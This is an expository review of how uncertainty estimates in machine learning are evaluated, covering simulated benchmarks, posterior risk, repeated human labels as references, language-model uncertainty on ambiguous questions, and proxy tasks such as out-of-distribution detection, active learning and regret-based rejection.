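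Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true Bayes error in the peer-review and credit worlds, especially when the memos included every factor. With so many attributes, the most similar case may not be very similar, and its outcome can differ for reasons that a better predictor would recognise. Removing the irrelevant details lowered the estimates but didn't fix the problem. An estimate that is too high makes a mediocre model look close to the best possible, so its developer may accept errors that more work could have prevented.

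They also measured multicalibration error, the largest weighted calibration gap across many overlapping subgroups. The true probabilities have zero error, but as with ECE, their measured error was positive at every sample size tried, purely by chance. A positive measured error on real data therefore does not by itself show that a model is miscalibrated for some subgroup.

A third test covered estimators that predict how true probabilities are distributed within a group of cases. A group that averages 50% could contain only cases near 50%, or a mix of cases near 0% and cases near 100%. To tell these apart, a tester needs several independent outcomes for each case, and a small number can mislead. If every case has a true probability of 50% and the tester sees two outcomes for each, about a quarter of the cases will have two positives and another quarter two negatives, so about half will look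 certain.

Dai and colleagues fitted such an estimator to two outcomes per case in the most uncertain credit setting. Its predicted distribution was on average 1.7 percentage points from the distribution of observed outcomes, but 14.4 points from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed as they increased the number of outcomes per case, up to 50. A tester with two or three labels per case would have seen the good fit but missed the large error.

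### Measuring ignorance as well as chance

ProbabilityBench measures the error in a probability, but many estimators also claim to show how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from limited data. To test that claim, a tester needs to know what the training data leaves open. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, obtain this for numerical predictions as follows:

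1. Take the inputs from a real dataset, such as chemical measurements of wines, and discard the real outcomes.
2. Choose a prior, which says how likely each possible function from inputs to outcomes is, and draw one function from it to serve as the truth.
3. Add random noise of known size to produce training data.
4. Use the same prior to calculate how plausible each function still is after seeing the training data. The result is called the posterior.
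5. Train each method on the same data and compare its uncertainty with a reference calculated from the posterior and the noise.

Since the same prior generated the truth and produced the posterior, the posterior correctly describes what someone could know from the data.

The reference is what Wizgall and colleagues call posterior risk, the expected loss of the model's prediction over all functions that are still plausible. For squared error, it has three parts:

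posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible true averages + (prediction − their mean)².

The noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the other two together are the epistemic part. The last one, the deployment gap, is the extra error from a prediction that isn't the best one for the available data.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure varies around an average with a variance of 25. Given the data, that average is equally likely to be 130 or 140, and the model predicts 141. The two possible averages have a mean of 135 and a variance of 25, and the deployment gap is (141 − 135)², or 36. The posterior risk is therefore 25 + 25 + 36 = 86. The last two terms, which total 61, are epistemic.

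Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty differently, and the choice matters a great deal here:

| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Variance of the plausible averages | 25 |
| Regret, if the true average is 140 | 1 |
| Regret, if the true average is 130 | 121 |
| Posterior risk minus noise variance | 61 |

Wizgall and colleagues object that the variance doesn't change however bad the prediction is, and that regret can be tiny by luck, even though nothing in the data could show that the model was right. Their measure averages the regret over the possibilities that are still plausible, which here means the average of 1 and 121. This is a sensible target for someone deciding in advance how far to trust a prediction, but the actual regret may be more relevant to an investigation after an accident.

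### How well 17 methods matched the reference

Wizgall and colleagues built 312 tasks by combining 13 datasets, three families of priors, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training inputs. The first way spread the training data evenly over the inputs, and the second left out the outermost fifth. They generated each task ten times and compared the methods' uncertainties with the reference using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

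Average correlations across the methods ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two methods that did best on both were a Gaussian process with a second process for the noise, and a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. An evidential network and a method that trains a second network to predict the first one's errors did worst. Every method's epistemic estimate matched the variance of the plausible averages better than it matched the full epistemic part of posterior risk, so the estimates tended to leave out errors in the methods' own predictions.

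Even a method with a rank correlation of 0.69 could make many dangerous mistakes. If the estimated and true uncertainties followed a joint normal distribution with that rank correlation, the tenth of cases the method ranked as most uncertain would include only about half of the true most uncertain tenth. A hospital that sent only the method's top tenth to doctors would miss the other half. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so a method could score 0.69 even if all its uncertainties were ten times too small.

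The evidential network has a known weakness that may explain part of its poor result. It learns only from outcomes, and the same predicted distribution of outcomes can be consistent with many splits between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the two parts add up to a variance of 10, the network can fit the data equally well with 9 and 1 or with 5 and 5. An extra penalty in training therefore largely determines the split, and it tends to raise the epistemic estimate where noise is high. In a tree-based method with the same kind of output, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 1.00, so the epistemic estimate added nothing to the aleatoric ranking.

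Some correlation between the two is legitimate, because a model learns less from noisy data. In these tasks, the correct values for the noise variance and the variance of the plausible averages had an average rank correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, so a test that required zero correlation would have faulted the ensemble for a correlation that the correct values also have.

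A neural network can map an unfamiliar input to almost the same internal representation as a training example, and an estimator that uses only this representation can't detect that the input is new. Wizgall and colleagues also found that spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch or shrink distances, partly remedies this. It raised the correlation with the epistemic reference by 0.10 to 0.11 for four such methods but didn't help ensembles.

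### When the simulator favours a method

A method has an advantage when its assumptions resemble the prior that generated the data. Wizgall and colleagues could measure this advantage because they drew their true functions from Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees or small neural networks. They ranked methods from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). The average rank of tree-based methods improved from 12.8 to 9.0 when trees had generated the data. A matching prior made less difference to methods that use Gaussian processes, which improved from 4.6 to 4.0, and to neural networks, which improved from 9.8 to 9.1.

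A study that used only the tree prior would therefore have made tree-based methods look much better than they did elsewhere. But the three best and two worst methods for epistemic uncertainty were the same under all three priors, so the match can't explain the main result. (In a separate experiment with wine data, a test on unfamiliar inputs ranked the methods quite differently in one of its two versions.)

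In all the tasks, the noise still followed a normal distribution, and its size depended only on the input. The outcomes were numbers rather than categories, and the neural networks that generated the data were small. The posteriors for trees and neural networks came from sampling rather than an exact formula. As a check, Wizgall and colleagues counted how often the true value fell inside the posterior's 90% intervals, and it did so 90% of the time for each family. They also replaced the tasks for which the neural-network sampler hadn't settled, which made up 5% to 9% of the random seeds.

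### Retraining on many datasets

A simulator can also generate as many new training sets as the tester wants. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, use this to measure where a model's errors come from. In their main example, the true function oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. A good estimator should report uncertainty due to lack of knowledge on the left and due to noise on the right.

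They drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each, with different random starting points. This gives three quantities:

- **Variation from training.** Networks trained on the same data differ because of their starting points and the order in which they see the examples.
- **Variation from data.** The average prediction for one training set differs from that for another.
- **Bias.** The average over all 200 networks can still be far from the true function.

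An ordinary ensemble trains all its networks on one dataset, so its disagreement reflects mainly the first. On the left, the ensemble's networks largely agreed with each other and were wrong. Their errors showed up in the noise estimate instead, because a network that learns its noise level from the size of its errors can't tell a systematic error from chance. In expectation,

estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (true average − prediction)².

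If the data has no noise and the prediction is off by 0.3, the network estimates a noise variance of 0.09. A developer would conclude that the uncertainty is irreducible, although a better model could remove all of it.

With 500 training points, the ensemble's average epistemic variance was 0.004, compared with 0.013 for the 200 retrained networks, so the ensemble's estimate left out most of the variation. The estimate also left out the ensemble's average bias of about 0.10, which alone adds at least 0.01 to the average squared error, more than the estimated variance does.

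Testers can also measure variation without a simulator if they have enough real data. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. Their results imply a total variance of about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, close to the part from training alone. But the true average duration of a given trip is still unknown, so testers can only approximate the bias.

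For safety-critical use, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data. The separate check is sound, but their own results don't fully support treating the estimates as lower bounds. In the simulated example with 500 points, two Bayesian methods reported average variances of 0.378 and 0.487, roughly 30 and 40 times the reference value. They attribute such high estimates to the methods' failure to learn the function. A user who treated these estimates as lower bounds would greatly overestimate how much additional data could help.

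The paper also suggests that methods that predict a model's loss directly can handle bias, since they learn from the model's actual errors. That is reasonable in principle, but the one Wizgall and colleagues tested was one of the two worst at estimating epistemic uncertainty. It had to learn from a single squared error per held-out case, and most of that error can be noise.

### From a simulator to a hospital

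Simulated probabilities are exact only for the simulator that produced them. In the credit example, the 51% depends on the assumption that 48% of such companies have a limited cash buffer, 27% a moderate one and 25% a substantial one. If Dai and colleagues had chosen 30%, 30% and 40% instead, the same memo would have had a true probability of 34%. These shares were not derived from data on real companies, so a model with excellent knowledge of real companies could score worse for using it.

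Examples let a model adapt to the simulated world, but 25 or 50 reveal little about a rule with eight interacting factors. The benchmark therefore tests both how well a model learns from a few examples and how closely its expectations match those of the people who wrote the rules. A bank could use it to reject a model that does worse than a constant forecast after seeing examples, but would need its own loan records to check whether a model with a good score works on real applicants.

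Failures on simulated data are more likely than successes to carry over to practice, but they don't always. Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimators that fail on a function with a single input have little hope of working on complex data. But they deliberately chose a function that is hard to learn in one region, and a method that fails there may do well on data without such a region. The example shows that an ensemble can be confidently wrong and label its error as noise, but not how often this happens in a hospital. The tests of evaluation methods are stronger evidence, because a method for estimating the Bayes error should work on any data distribution, and the 4,000 clean, correctly labelled cases in these tests are more than many hospitals have.

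The disagreement over definitions would remain even with a perfect simulator. Jiménez and colleagues average over the training sets a developer might have had, whereas Wizgall and colleagues consider only the actual one. Suppose a model has seen no patients over 90 and always predicts the same value for them, whatever its training set. If that value happens to be right, the prediction has no variation or bias, so epistemic uncertainty is zero by Jiménez and colleagues' measure. Wizgall and colleagues' measure, posterior risk, would still be high because nothing in the data shows that the prediction is right. A hospital deciding whether to let the model treat a 93-year-old needs posterior risk, while a developer comparing training procedures may prefer Jiménez and colleagues' measure.

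## Repeated human labels as a reference for uncertainty

A simulator gives exact probabilities, but only for invented cases. For real images and texts, a tester can ask many people to label the same input and treat the share who give each answer as that answer's true probability. If 45 of 50 people call a blurry photo a cat and five call it a dog, the reference is 90% cat and 10% dog. The tester can then check a model's probabilities on that one photo, without pooling it with others. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses such shares to calculate models' regret.

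### How researchers collected the labels

| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photos | about 51 | Which of ten objects the photo shows |
| ChaosNLI | 4,645 short texts | 100 | Whether a statement follows from a text, or which of two explanations is likelier |
| DCIC | Ten sets of 310 to 15,000 images | 4.5 to 100 on average | Plankton types, turkey injuries, the quality of MRI scans and others |
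| APPA-REAL | 7,591 faces | 33 to 38 on average | How old the person looks |
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest CT scans | up to 4 | Where lung nodules are and how likely they are to be malignant |

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built CIFAR-10H from the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos 32 pixels wide. They chose this low-resolution set partly because people rarely disagree about sharp photos. Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 images. An obvious image appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the work of 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. Even at this resolution, about 95% of labels match the majority for their image, so most of the photos are of little use for testing how a model handles ambiguity, though a few are very useful. For example, Schmarje, Grossmann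 and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, show a photo that CIFAR-10 lists as a cat, although only 4% of people chose "cat".

Nie, Zhou and Bansal deliberately looked for disagreement when they built ChaosNLI, the dataset in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). They took two thirds of the items from two older datasets with five labels per item, keeping only items where three of the five labels agreed. With 100 new labels per item, the majority answer changed for 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. One item pairs a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labellers thought the statement definitely followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it might or might not be true. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought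 Reasoning* (2026) compares language models' answer distributions with the human ones in ChaosNLI.

Schmarje and colleagues assembled the DCIC collection from ten image datasets, including CIFAR-10H, and hired workers to add labels where there were too few. The average numbers of labels per image in the table can be misleading. For example, the plankton images have 24 labels on average with a standard deviation of 44, so a few images with very many labels raise the average, and many images have far fewer than 24.

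For APPA-REAL, ChaLearn's *Dataset description* reports an average of 38 votes per face, though its total of about 250,000 votes implies an average of 33. It reports a standard error of 0.3 years for the average age guess. The average is therefore stable, but the share of votes for any single age is based on only a few people's guesses.

The medical dataset, LIDC-IDRI, has far fewer readers. According to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, four radiologists first read each scan alone, then saw each other's marks and read it again. They did not have to agree, but their final labels are not independent.

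### How many labels are enough

Suppose 90% of all suitable labellers would give a certain answer. With n independent labels, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n):

| Labels | Standard error of the share | Chance that all labels agree | Average measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 73% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 59% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.03 | under 0.01% | 0.32 |

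The last column shows that small panels also underestimate entropy on average. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible answers, and is zero if everybody agrees. The true value here is 0.33 nats, but a panel of three readers can only give 0, if they are unanimous, or 0.64, if they split two to one. The average over many such panels is only about half the true value.

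Entropy is too low on average because its curve bends downwards. An observed share that is too high lowers entropy by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. A standard correction adds (K − 1) / 2n, where K is the number of possible answers. This roughly corrects the average over many items, but the values for individual items are still far off.

The entropy missing from a small panel's labels is counted as model error. Suppose a model reports a probability of 90%, and this is exactly right. Measured against three-reader panels, its KL divergence would still average 0.15 nats, about the same as the true divergence of a model that reports 1% when the probability is 10%. With 50 labels per scan, the average would fall to 0.01 nats. A tester with three readers per scan could therefore attribute the divergence to a gap in what the model has learned, when it comes only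 from the size of the panel.

Even 50 labels are too few for rare answers. An answer with a true share of 1% has a 61% chance of never appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, scoring against those labels doesn't penalize a model for giving it zero probability.

Nie and colleagues provide some evidence that small panels can miss disagreement. They collected 50 new labels for each of 100 items on which all five original labellers had agreed. The entropy of the original labels was zero for every item. The entropy of the new labels averaged 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the low-agreement items from the same source.

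### Why people disagree

Those 0.31 nats may partly reflect worker error rather than ambiguity. Nie and colleagues tested their workers on control items with a nearly unanimous answer. About 40% of applicants for the two low-agreement parts failed the entry test, and later checks blocked more. The remaining workers got only about 92% of the control items right. Errors at that rate alone would give a clear item an entropy of about 0.28 nats, so a model that is rightly certain about it would look overconfident.

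Disagreement can also come from how researchers ask for labels or count them. DCIC includes two versions of a set of plant photos tagged by volunteers. One version counts only volunteers who gave a photo exactly one of six possible tags, and 89% of its labels match the majority. The other also counts volunteers who gave several tags, and only 67% of its labels match, even though the plants are no more ambiguous.

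Readers also differ from one another. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists marked the visual signs of a common skin cancer on the same 204 images. Any two of three dermatologists nearly agreed on 74% to 78% of the images, but each nearly agreed with the fourth on only 47% to 52%. Because the images were the same, the difference must come from the readers. The fourth may be less skilled, more skilled or using a different standard, and agreement rates can't show which. Labels from a panel that included this dermatologist would show much more "uncertainty" than labels from one that didn't.

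Some disagreement comes from the input, and it can be medically important. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, studied outlines that several people had drawn around the same skin lesions. The amount of overlap between the outlines was associated with whether the lesion was malignant, which makes sense because malignant lesions often have irregular borders. A model could also predict the overlap from the image alone, with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would not be possible if the disagreement came only from carelessness.

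A tester can partly separate the causes of disagreement between readers by showing them some cases twice. If each reader gives the same answer both times but the readers differ, they probably apply different standards. If readers often change their own answers, the case is hard or they are careless, and easy control cases can help show which. More labels alone reduce only the sampling error, so they would not correct a misunderstanding that all the readers share.

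### A panel or a biopsy

The share of radiologists who call a lung nodule malignant can differ from the probability that it is malignant, which is what matters to the patient. If nine of ten radiologists think a nodule is benign, it doesn't follow that one in ten such nodules is malignant. All ten could agree that a nodule is benign when 5% of nodules like it are cancer, or they could split evenly over a kind that is almost never cancer.

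APPA-REAL records each person's real age alongside the guesses, so it shows how far opinion differs from fact. *From Apparent to Real Age* finds that the guesses are consistently biased for some attributes of the faces, including gender, ethnicity, makeup and expression. More votes would not remove such a bias. Even a model that matched the votes perfectly, and so captured how old people look, would be badly calibrated for their real age.

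The panel is the right target when the question is about human judgement. One DCIC dataset has about 100 ratings of image quality for each of 310 MRI scans. No later test could reveal a scan's true quality, so the spread of opinions is the best available answer. The spread of labels in ChaosNLI is also the best available answer if the aim is to model how people understand ordinary language. A panel is also useful for planning referrals, because sending a case to a second doctor helps less if doctors split evenly on it.

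For a diagnosis, a later test result is usually the better target, but it has problems of its own:

- **Pathologists disagree too.** *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in which specialists reading tissue samples had an average Cohen's κ of about 0.5. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common diagnoses, 0.5 would mean agreeing on 75% of cases.
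- **Most patients never have the test.** According to *Multi-View Soft Attention-Based Model for the Classification of Lung Cancer-Associated Disabilities*, LIDC-IDRI has clinical diagnoses for only 157 of its 1,010 patients. Doctors tend to order biopsies for suspicious cases, so the results say little about cases that everybody considered harmless.
- **A biopsy gives one outcome per patient.** The tester therefore has to pool patients again, as in an ordinary calibration check.

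A hospital that wants to act on a model's probability of cancer should check it against test results where they exist, and follow up at least a sample of the patients who had no biopsy. It can use a panel's labels to find scans that are hard to read, but shouldn't treat the share of panelists who label a scan as cancer as the probability of disease.

Researchers often reduce a panel's labels to a single label, which discards the disagreement. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy* uses the radiologists' median malignancy score on a scale from 1 to 5. It counts nodules scored 2 or below as benign and 4 or above as malignant, and excludes those in between from its metrics. A model's performance on the nodules that radiologists found hardest to classify therefore has no effect on its score. As an alternative, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine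 Learning Evaluations* describes versions of AUROC and similar metrics that accept a probability as the label.

### Language models and questions with several right answers

Most tests of uncertainty in language models use questions with one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied questions with several right answers, such as which drug to take for type 2 diabetes. They needed a reference distribution for each question, but collecting 50 human answers to each of thousands of factual questions is expensive, so they estimated these distributions by counting facts in Wikipedia.

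They started from two sets of questions with lists of valid answers, MAQA and AmbigQA. For each answer, they searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both the answer and the key words of the question, then used a language model to check that the passage stated the fact. Each answer's share of the matching passages became its reference probability. When the question asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, they found 32 mentions of fuel, 31 of heat and 25 of oxygen, or roughly a third each. When it asked for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, or 67% and 33%. The final sets had 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections produced similar distributions and nearly the same results.

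They then sampled 30 answers per question from each model, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the KL divergence between the reference and the model's distribution. This was the true error that an estimator should track. They tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5), each before and after training to follow instructions. Their score, concordance, is the probability that an estimator ranks two questions in the right order by true error, so 0.5 is chance. The results for Gemma before instruction training are typical:

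| Estimator | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers, grouped by meaning | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Spread of the answers, weighted by relevance | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Effect of putting a wrong answer in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe of the model's internal activations | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
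| Small neural network on the same activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all models and estimators, concordance ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA and 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. The figures are higher on AmbigQA than on MAQA largely because many AmbigQA questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than chance.

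Tomov and colleagues explain the fall mathematically. If there is one right answer, the KL divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives it. A model that spreads its probability over many answers can't give much to the right one, so its error must be large. A model that concentrates its probability on a few answers can still be confidently wrong, but this can't happen often if its average loss is low.

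When several answers can be right, a model's error can't be calculated from its output alone. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers. Its error is zero if the true shares are also 50% and 50%, but ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if only one of the answers is right. The output is the same in both cases. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't determine the error either. Three models that are each certain of a different answer disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction has zero error if all three answers are equally likely.

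The uncertainty of more capable models may be harder to judge when a question has several right answers. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the concordance of the entropy estimator rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A small model often spreads its probability over many guesses because it hasn't learned any of the answers, so high entropy still indicates a lack of knowledge. A larger model more often spreads its probability because it has learned several right answers.

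However, these results depend on a strict definition of error. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, but its divergence from the Wikipedia shares is about 0.9 nats. A model that answers wrongly half the time, and otherwise names Elsa and Anna in the same proportions as Wikipedia, has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. For someone who wants the name of a princess, the first model is clearly better. Wikipedia counts are also a poor guide to medicine, because how often articles mention metformin isn't the probability that it suits a particular patient. Tomov and colleagues show convincingly that spread doesn't measure how far a model is from a reference distribution, but this doesn't settle whether spread helps to find wrong answers.

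### When the question itself is unclear

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, come closer to answering that question because they accept any valid answer as correct. They used GPT-5 and human checkers to write 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any one of several right answers, and one lacks a detail the model needs. For example, the incomplete version of a question about the first football club to win three named cups might replace the cups' names with "those tournaments". For the incomplete questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer counts as correct.

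They tested 16 estimators on five models, using a score that is 1 if an estimator hands over the wrong answers first and 0 if it picks at random. Entropy grouped by meaning scored an average of 0.59 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on those with several, which is a substantial fall but still useful. The published figures imply that the average barely changed for the three smaller models, from 0.58 to 0.55, but fell from about 0.60 to 0.25 for the two strongest, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. This fits the trend with model size that Tomov and colleagues found.

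Estimators report too little uncertainty when a question is missing a detail, although they report too much when a question has several right answers. Uncertainty was lower on the incomplete questions than on ordinary questions that the model got wrong. The model typically uses the same interpretation each time it answers an incomplete question, so its sampled answers agree and each has a high probability.

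The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the incomplete questions, and three of the five never did. This is partly because the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer. But many applications use similar prompts, which would leave the uncertainty score as the user's only possible warning, and the scores here were low. Neither study tested reasoning models, which may detect missing details more often.

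Medical questions often lack important details. If a parent asks for a drug dose without giving the child's weight, a model could assume a typical weight and give the same dose every time. A test set for a medical model should therefore include questions with essential details removed, and confident answers to them should count as errors.

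## Indirect tests: unfamiliar inputs and data selection

Measuring regret requires the true probability of each outcome, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Most researchers therefore judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by a proxy task, in which gaps in what the model has learned should have some other observable effect. Two proxy tasks are common.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. The tester trains a model on one dataset, mixes that dataset's test inputs with inputs from elsewhere, and calculates the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set out a standard version of this test, in which the unfamiliar images come from other datasets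 or are distorted versions of familiar ones.

In active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label next. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, so labels should help most where this uncertainty is high. In a typical test, the model starts with 1,000 labelled photos and picks the 1,000 it is most uncertain about from a large unlabelled pool. The tester adds labels for these photos, retrains the model and repeats this several times. The estimator's score is the average accuracy of the retrained models.

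### What each task rewards

Paplhám and colleagues worked out which score would be best for each task if the tester knew everything about the data. These scores differ, so the best score for one task can do badly on another.

For OOD detection, the best score is a ratio of densities:

(how common the input is among unfamiliar data) / (how common it is among familiar data).

A theorem that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 implies that no score catches more unfamiliar inputs than the likelihood ratio at the same rate of false alarms. But the ratio doesn't depend on the model's predictions or on the right answers, so it doesn't measure regret. For example, a model trained on adults' chest scans might have zero regret on a teenager's scan, even though the scan is unfamiliar, because it reads the scan correctly. The same model could have high regret on a common kind of adult scan that it misreads.

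Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training set grows, while unfamiliar inputs continue to exist. A model trained on millions of images of cats and dogs can be sure how to tell them apart and still confidently call an aeroplane a dog. In one of the paper's experiments, a model that estimated its epistemic uncertainty got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

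For active learning, the best single example to label is the one with the largest expected fall in error after retraining:

value of a label = current average loss − expected average loss after retraining with that label.

How much a label lowers the average loss depends on how it changes predictions for all patients. Suppose a rare kind of scan makes up 0.1% of cases and has a regret of 0.5, while a common kind makes up 20% and has a regret of 0.02. A label that removed all the regret on the rare kind would lower the average loss by 0.0005, while one that removed half the regret on the common kind would lower it by 0.002, four times as much.

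In active learning, if the aim is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from a single label, the best score for an ideal Bayesian model equals its expected regret under log loss. But benchmarks usually measure the retrained model's accuracy instead.

Regret itself is the best score for avoiding reducible error. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, proposed a model that declines to answer when its expected regret exceeds a fixed cost. This differs from ordinary selective prediction, which declines when the total expected loss is high. Consider two photos from Paplhám and colleagues:

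| | True probability of cat | Model's probability of cat | Unavoidable log loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Photo 2 | 100% | 55% | 0 | 0.60 |

Selective prediction would hand over photo 1 first, although no model could do better on it. A rule based on regret would hand over photo 2, where a better model or a person could help.

Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional example where they could calculate every best score exactly. The true function oscillates rapidly in one region, training data is sparse in another, and the outcomes are noisy in a third. They used each score to pick out a fifth of the inputs. The inputs picked for selective prediction were in the noisy region, those picked for regret were where the model was wrong, and those picked for OOD detection were in the region with little data. The inputs picked for OOD detection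 had almost no overlap with those picked for selective prediction.

### Limiting risk and regret together

A hospital might want to limit both the average loss on the cases a model decides and the part of that loss that a better model would avoid. Let A be the unavoidable expected loss on an input (its true aleatoric uncertainty) and E the regret (its true epistemic uncertainty), so the total is A + E. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, among all rules that respect both limits, the one with the highest acceptance rate accepts an input when

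(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1.

The weight λ depends on how hard each limit is to meet. Suppose each unit of total loss carries a penalty w, and each unit of regret an additional penalty v. The penalty for accepting an input is then w(A + E) + vE, or wA + (w + v)E. Dividing by 2w + v makes the two weights sum to one and gives λ = (w + v) / (2w + v). If only the limit on total loss matters, v is zero, λ is ½, and the rule is ordinary selective prediction. If only the limit on regret matters, w is zero, λ is 1, and the rule uses regret alone. In the two-photo example, the rule hands over photo 2 first once λ exceeds about 0.54.

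The theorem assumes that the average loss and regret are finite and that ties are negligible. It also uses the true values of A and E, but a model can only estimate them.

### Fourteen methods on four tasks

To see whether the tasks disagree in practice, Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on the datasets with repeated human labels described in the previous section. They plotted regret curves, which show the average regret among accepted inputs at each acceptance rate. They then scaled the area under each curve so that 0 means the best possible order and 1 a random one. For each pair of tasks, they calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings of the methods:

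| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and OOD detection, similar inputs | 0.18 | | 0.64 |
| Regret and OOD detection, very different inputs | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

For CIFAR-10H, the similar inputs were small photos of other kinds of objects, and the very different ones included handwritten digits and textures. For APPA-REAL, the similar inputs were faces of dolls, drawings and animals. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs.

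The last row shows that randomness in training doesn't explain the low correlations on CIFAR-10H. But fourteen methods are a small sample, and chance typically moves a correlation between unrelated rankings by almost 0.3, so the 0.18 doesn't prove that the tasks are unrelated for methods in general. Still, choosing among these fourteen by OOD detection could easily lead to one that does poorly on regret. An ensemble of five networks came first in active learning and in detecting similar inputs, but eighth on regret. SWAG, which samples variations of a network based on snapshots from late in its training, came second on regret but 11th and 12th in the two kinds of OOD detection.

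The regret ranking depends on the choice of loss. An evidential network came first under log loss, with a scaled area of 0.15, but 13th under the Brier score. Rankings can differ because the same prediction can have high regret under one loss and none under another. For example, if the true probability of a cat is 90% and the model predicts 55%, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss but zero if only the final answer counts, because "cat" is still the best answer.

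Scaling the area also hides how wrong a model is. Before scaling, the evidential network had the worst area of all fourteen under log loss, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. It ordered its inputs well by regret, but its probabilities were so far from the human labels that its accepted answers still had the most regret. A hospital choosing a complete system should look at the unscaled figure.

Paplhám and colleagues then tried active learning with the true regret as the score, which is what a perfect estimator would report. This should have worked very well if active learning were a good test of epistemic uncertainty. On DCIC, the median result was 0.2% worse than random selection for models trained on the full spread of human labels, and 4% worse for models trained on one label per image. On APPA-REAL, true regret beat random selection by 2.8% and 7.5%, but standard scores, such as the entropy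 of the model's prediction, generally did better.

On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing examples for the same kind of network. Under log loss, a method's active learning score had a correlation of 0.76 with how low the retrained models' average regret was, but only 0.17 with how well an uncertainty estimate ordered that regret. This suggests that active learning mostly measures whether the chosen examples produce a good model.

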